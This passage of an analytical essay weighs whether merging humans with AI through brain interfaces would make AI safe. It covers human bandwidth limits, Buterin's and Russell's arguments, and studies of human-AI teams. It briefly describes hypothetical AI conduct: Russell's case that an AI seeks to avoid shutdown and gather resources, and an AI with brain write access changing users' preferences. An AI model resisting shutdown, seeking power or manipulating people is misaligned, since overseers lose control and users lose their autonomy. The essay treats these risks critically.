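Even if engineers solve all of these problems, a person wearing an ultrasound probe might not be able to communicate nearly as fast as the probe receives data. According to Aleph, a probe already receives terabytes per hour, and a single terabyte per hour is about 2.2 billion bits per second.

Jiang explains why this doesn't follow. "Bandwidth" can refer to the raw data a device records, the brain states that software can tell apart in that data, or what the person manages to express. The amount of raw data can grow enormously while the amount the person expresses barely changes. For example, more electrodes might make a decoder much more accurate without helping its user decide what to say next.

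The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister tried to measure the last of these in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). Across tasks as different as typing, perception and memory, they found that people typically process about 10 bits per second. A bit here is one yes-or-no choice that affects the outcome of the task, so how hard a typist hits the keys doesn't count. Someone who types 120 five-letter words a minute produces ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. By the same arithmetic, the man with the speech implant communicates at a little under 3 bits per second.

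Other neuroscientists have disputed the figure in print. One problem is that it leaves out much of the information used to control movement. Someone turning a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions per second about which face to turn, but their fingers also constantly adjust their grip and force, and the measure counts these adjustments only if they change the result. A BCI that controlled a robot hand might need to carry a lot of that information. Existing measurements also come from people using their ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain that is never expressed. Jiang accepts that the size of any such stream is an open question, but he doubts that it is enormous, partly because the brain evolved to control a body and its timing seems to fit how fast muscles work.

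I would not treat 10 as a fixed limit, but those who expect a gain of many orders of magnitude bear the burden of proof.

 Someone could meet it by showing a person with an implant who reliably outpaces a fast talker.

A device sensitive enough to read more of the brain would also pick up words the user considered and rejected, emotions they would rather hide, and movements they were about to cancel. Musk passed over this problem when he assured Urban that nobody would be able to read a user's thoughts, because "you would have to will it". As Jiang points out, software that can decode all this still needs some way for the user to confirm which parts they mean. Good predictions can reduce the number of confirmations, much as autocomplete saves typing, but each remaining one takes time. Past a certain point, the speed of communication is limited by how quickly the user can make up their mind.

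The limit matters more as AI systems get faster and more numerous. Suppose that 10,000 AI agents work on a hard mathematical problem for 88 hours. A mathematician is linked to them the whole time, never sleeps, and supplies information at 10 bits per second:

$$88 \times 3600\ \text{s} \times 10\ \text{bits/s} \approx 3.2\ \text{million bits}$$

Divided equally, that is about 317 bits per agent. At one bit per character, each agent would receive roughly 60 words of individual guidance in three and a half days. An interface ten times as fast would raise this to about 600 words, about a page.

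Dividing the bits equally is the least favourable way to use them, however. If the mathematician sent the same instructions to every agent, each would receive all 3.2 million bits, enough for more than half a million words. Useful decisions can also take very few bits. A veto takes one. Picking one plan out of a million takes about 20, since $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million, or two seconds at 10 bits per second. Heads of large organisations work in roughly this way, setting goals and rejecting proposals without directing each employee's work.

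But those two seconds cover only sending the choice. The mathematician also has to read and understand the options, which is slow too. At twenty minutes per plan, they could read 264 plans in the 88 hours, or about one for every 38 agents. They would have to accept the rest without reading them, or rely on an AI to pick out the ones worth reading.

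## Would merging make AI safe?

The mathematician can safely leave most of the plans unread only if the agents are aligned, meaning that they are trying to do what the mathematician wants. Some supporters of the merge hope that a close enough connection would align them. Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that once an AI is part of us, its motives would be "intrinsically tied to ours". McConaghy's slides, *bci/acc*, present brain interfaces as "A Path to Manage AI Risk".

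A more modest claim is that augmentation will help people stay capable and involved once AI is safe enough to live with. Altman's essay depends on the bolder claim that merging would make AI safe, because it presents the merge as the way to avoid a conflict with superhuman AI.

### Buterin's argument

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, makes a fuller case for merging than Altman does. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) starts from a similar premise, that somebody will eventually build superintelligent AI unless a world government can stop every small group with laptops and graphics chips. Buterin expects this AI to think a thousand times faster than people, so he thinks people could not compete with it using tools they operate by hand.

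He doubts that a single international body could take charge of such AI, because people don't trust anyone with that much power. In all nine of the Twitter polls he ran, most respondents preferred delaying such AI by ten years for everyone to giving one group a monopoly. Letting many groups build rival AIs might preserve a balance of power for a while, but an AI that improves itself could pull ahead of the rest, and even a stable balance among AIs would leave humans as pets. So he would rather bring people and AI ever closer together. He starts with image editors in which the artist and the AI take turns, moves on to BCIs that cut the time for each exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and perhaps ends with uploading.

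Buterin thinks merging could be safer because people who give feedback at every step have less reason to hand the high-level planning to the AI, which then has fewer chances to go wrong on its own. This is a better argument than Altman's because it gives the human something to do. But it assumes that the human can keep up. While a person spends 20 minutes considering a plan, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster does the equivalent of two weeks' thinking. A link with a millisecond delay would do little to shorten the 20 minutes.

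### The conflict premise

Altman expects a conflict because humans and superhuman AI would be two species that both want to run the planet. But whether they fight would depend on the AI's goals rather than its species. People fight each other even though they belong to one species, and most other species are not competing with us for control of the planet.

A merge would have no conflict to prevent if engineers could build a superintelligence with no wish to dominate anyone. In Scientific American, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed doing this with a machine whose only purpose would be to realise human values. It would start out unsure what those values are and learn about them from the choices people make, and it would have no innate desire to protect itself. Nobody knows whether this would work for a superintelligence.

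Now suppose that engineers can't do this. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell (2019) explains why an AI might seek power even if nobody meant it to. A machine can't achieve its objective once it's switched off, so staying on becomes a subgoal of almost any objective. Acquiring resources does too. Connecting the machine to a brain doesn't change its objective. In *Human Compatible*, the book he adapted the article from, Russell suggests that if people need brain surgery to survive a technology, building it that way was probably a mistake.

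The best reply comes from Musk, who said in 2017 that a tightly linked AI "wouldn't be 'other'" (quoted in Naomi Bashkansky's *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, 2026). It would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, the older parts of the brain involved in emotion and basic drives. The cortex is much better at planning, yet it spends a lot of its time satisfying those drives. Perhaps people could similarly supply the desires and leave the planning to AI.

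However, the cortex and the limbic system evolved together, in bodies that lived or died as a unit. An AI in a data centre doesn't die with its user, and nothing about the connection makes it care what the user wants. Its makers would have to train it to care, which is alignment again. (Even inside the brain the arrangement is not very harmonious, as anyone on a diet can confirm.)

Brain interfaces might still help researchers with alignment. Dean Ball points out in his Hyperdimensional essay that people know a great deal they can't put into words. He thinks an AI with enough brain data might state its user's desires better than the user can. Brain data would be useful extra evidence for a machine of Russell's kind, which learns people's values from their choices, although the data would reflect cravings as well as considered values. But researchers could collect a lot of it from volunteers,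 without everyone else having to merge.

### Timing

In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, host Rob Wiblin told Buterin that merging would probably come too late to deal with rogue AI. Wiblin thought very dangerous AI could exist within five or ten years and expected brain interfaces to take longer.

Events since then have favoured Wiblin. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that on November 23 Anthropic released a proof of VP≠VNP, a conjecture about which algebraic calculations are inherently hard. Researchers had regarded it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem. OpenAI released its own proof later that day. Merge Labs, meanwhile, expects its work to take "many years".

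Even on an optimistic schedule, merging looks too slow to happen before superintelligence arrives. Bashkansky now works at Conduit, a startup that trains AI to turn brain signals into text without surgery. She has imagined a series of future scenes that she calls optimistic but highly plausible. In them, she directs AI agents through a headband in 2027, Conduit has begun working on writing to the brain by 2030, and by 2035 her AI feels like "a sixth sense and another limb". Torres reports that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all expect superintelligence within five years, which means by 2031. If they are right, superintelligence will arrive about four years before the close union in Bashkansky's story.

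One answer is to slow AI down until the interfaces catch up. Buterin told Wiblin that delaying frontier AI only ever gives people more time, so they need to decide how to use it. He would use it to develop technology that empowers people and might lead to merging. This position is consistent, but it relies on the delay to keep people safe in the meantime, and the case for using the extra years for alignment research is at least as strong.

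Buterin also saw a political benefit in a large brain-interface industry, which would have the money and motive to argue against AI that is fully separate from humans. But OpenAI is reportedly the largest investor in Merge Labs, so the industry may not oppose the AI companies very strongly.

### Competition

Wiblin also asked Buterin to imagine designing the fastest possible machine for flying from New York to London. Nobody would build it around a live bird, because the bird would only slow it down. Wiblin expected a human brain to hold back an AI in the same way. Companies and governments that had adopted AI to keep up with their rivals would then have the same reason to drop the human.

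In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already questioned how much brain-computer interfaces would help. He argued that the eyes already send the brain millions of bits per second and the slow part is making sense of them, so faster input would do little for a healthy person.

Buterin replied that flight is easy to specify, whereas success in the human world often depends on politics, deception and detecting it in others, which we evolved to do. He added that engineers are in a sense already building the aeroplane around a bird, because they train AI on terabytes of human text and video. I think this weakens his case, because an AI that has learned from human writing can use what it learned without a living human attached. Buterin accepted that competition might squeeze people out in the long run.

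Experiments on human-AI teams provide some evidence, although they don't involve superintelligence. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. To compare different tasks, they used a statistic called Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

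$$g \approx \frac{\text{team's average score} - \text{comparison's average score}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

Human-AI teams did better than people working alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone ($g = -0.23$). When the human was better than the AI, the team usually beat both ($g = 0.46$). When the AI was better, adding the human made the result worse ($g = -0.54$).

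One research group whose work they discuss found both patterns using the same experimental design:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule it. That is a serious problem for a plan that relies on humans to supervise a superintelligence.

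Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) looked only at generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies, and found a similar pattern in 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again beat people working alone ($g = 0.53$). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 results that allowed a comparison with AI alone, teams did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.35$). Teams tended to do better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, but this finding is exploratory and doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

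The comparison is a little unfair to teams, because it uses hindsight to identify the better performer, while a real organisation has to guess in advance. Peer review also takes time, so many of the studies probably tested models well behind those of late 2026. Better models might make good partners, but they would also outperform humans on more tasks, and adding a human lowered performance on tasks where the AI was already ahead.

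Experts are still useful in research. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), a paper on finding short networks that connect a set of points, includes two theorems based on ideas that the researchers developed in discussions with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The researchers then checked the work themselves. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, Oppenheim (2026) examined a Stanford physicist's paper that credits the same model and claims a quantum theory of gravity. He found that the paper solved none of the big problems that had stalled its approach in the 1980s, but he thinks it is probably only a matter of time before AI comes for quantum gravity.

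Supporters could accept that human-AI teams will be slower but argue that the world should require them anyway. Wiblin called this possibility "a heavy lift". A world able to ban AI that works without a human could probably also enforce safety rules on the AI itself.

### Control

A link that writes to the brain allows influence in both directions. Bashkansky looks forward to this and wants to feel what her coding agent "feels". But the same link could let the AI, or the company that owns it, change what the user wants. Altman worries that a model could accidentally persuade the world, and a brain link could give it more direct influence than a chat window does.

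Write access to the brain would also create a bad way of getting "one team", because an AI could reach agreement with people by changing what they want instead of adopting their goals. According to Russell, social media algorithms have already learned to get more clicks by manipulating users' preferences, and they did so only through a screen. Write access would also undermine Russell's own proposal that AI learn people's values from their choices, because an AI that can alter those choices can't treat them as independent evidence of those values.

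Buterin acknowledges the danger of "literally reading and writing to people's minds". He wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead the work, instead of companies with proprietary technology. Open-source development would help outsiders find back doors in an implant, but it wouldn't show what the AI connected to the implant was trying to do. For now, investor-backed companies such as Neuralink and Merge Labs are prominent in the field.

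The read-only interface that Altman said he might want would prevent direct tampering, but the AI could still ignore the thoughts it received. A link that is safer for the user is also less like the merger that was supposed to give humans and AI the same motives.

### Who gets to join

Altman wants the merger to include everyone, and Torres thinks tech billionaires would never allow that. Torres is guessing at their motives, and Mikhail Shapiro of Merge Labs told Core Memory that the company wants its technology to be "usable by as many people as possible". Cost is a stronger reason to doubt that everyone could merge. Making enough gene therapy for one adult today is estimated to cost more than $100,000. Even at $100,000 each, treating the world's more than five billion adults would cost over $500 trillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year.

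Prices would presumably fall, as they did for phones, but some people would merge years before others could. Buterin replies that there is already a divide between those who can use ChatGPT and those who can't, and that superintelligent AI acting independently of humans would make inequality worse. Even if he is right, merging may not prevent conflict, because if two groups that want to be dominant are bound to fight, merged and unmerged humans could fight too.

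Ball has the opposite worry, that people who don't want to merge won't be able to refuse. He hopes they can opt out for medical, religious or other personal reasons, but he isn't sure this will be possible and doubts that markets alone would allow it. If people needed an interface to keep a job, some would merge only because they had to.

### Whether the person survives

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in her 2019 book *Artificial You* that someone who merges with AI might not survive the process. Enthusiasts often assume that a person is a pattern of information that could continue on different hardware. Schneider objects that replacing enough of a brain with AI would change the pattern, perhaps so much that the result would be someone else. If the pattern were instead copied exactly while the original person was still alive, two people would have the same pattern, and they could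 not both be the original.

People survive gradual changes such as growing up, forgetting things and getting cochlear implants, but this doesn't tell us how much of a brain someone can replace before that person no longer exists. Schneider's argument is therefore a very serious concern for someone considering uploading. It has much less force against a device that only detects attempted speech.

Torres makes a similar argument about the human species. Uploaded minds would have no bodies, would never age and could share memories directly, so Torres would classify them as a new species, "digital posthumans". If everyone uploaded, no biological humans would be left. Truthdig concludes that the only way Altman sees for humanity to avoid extinction would itself make humanity extinct.

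This is a fair objection to uploading everyone, but neither of the 2017 essay's examples, electrodes and friendship with a chatbot, requires anyone to leave their body. Truthdig argues that only digital humans could be on one team with AI, because AI can't become biological. That doesn't follow, since a shepherd and a sheepdog work together well. Torres also accepts technologies that enhance people as human beings, such as pacemakers and electrodes that ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease.

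### Staying involved

The modest claim applies to a world in which alignment has worked and superhuman AI reliably looks after people. Wiblin told Buterin that he could imagine enjoying such a life, much as he had enjoyed childhood, when his parents handled things he didn't understand. Buterin answered that many people would choose a harsher life as a lion over a peaceful one as a sheep, and pointed to people who have made tens of millions of dollars and still don't retire. Wiblin suspected that such people get disproportionate news coverage, and that many others are happy with a quiet family life.

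Augmentation appeals to people who want to stay involved. Ball expects everyone to have the equivalent of a company of ten AI workers, then a hundred, then a thousand, and thinks augmented brains are probably the only way to keep up. Blania makes a similar case for Merge Labs, telling Core Memory that a brain interface "makes this technology meaningful to us".

The team experiments support part of this, since people generally did better with AI than without it. But they did so without brain implants, and Ball concedes that all we need may be a breakthrough in user interface design. If AI is already safe, people can also wait for decades of clinical trials before deciding whether they want an implant, and nobody has to get one to protect the species.
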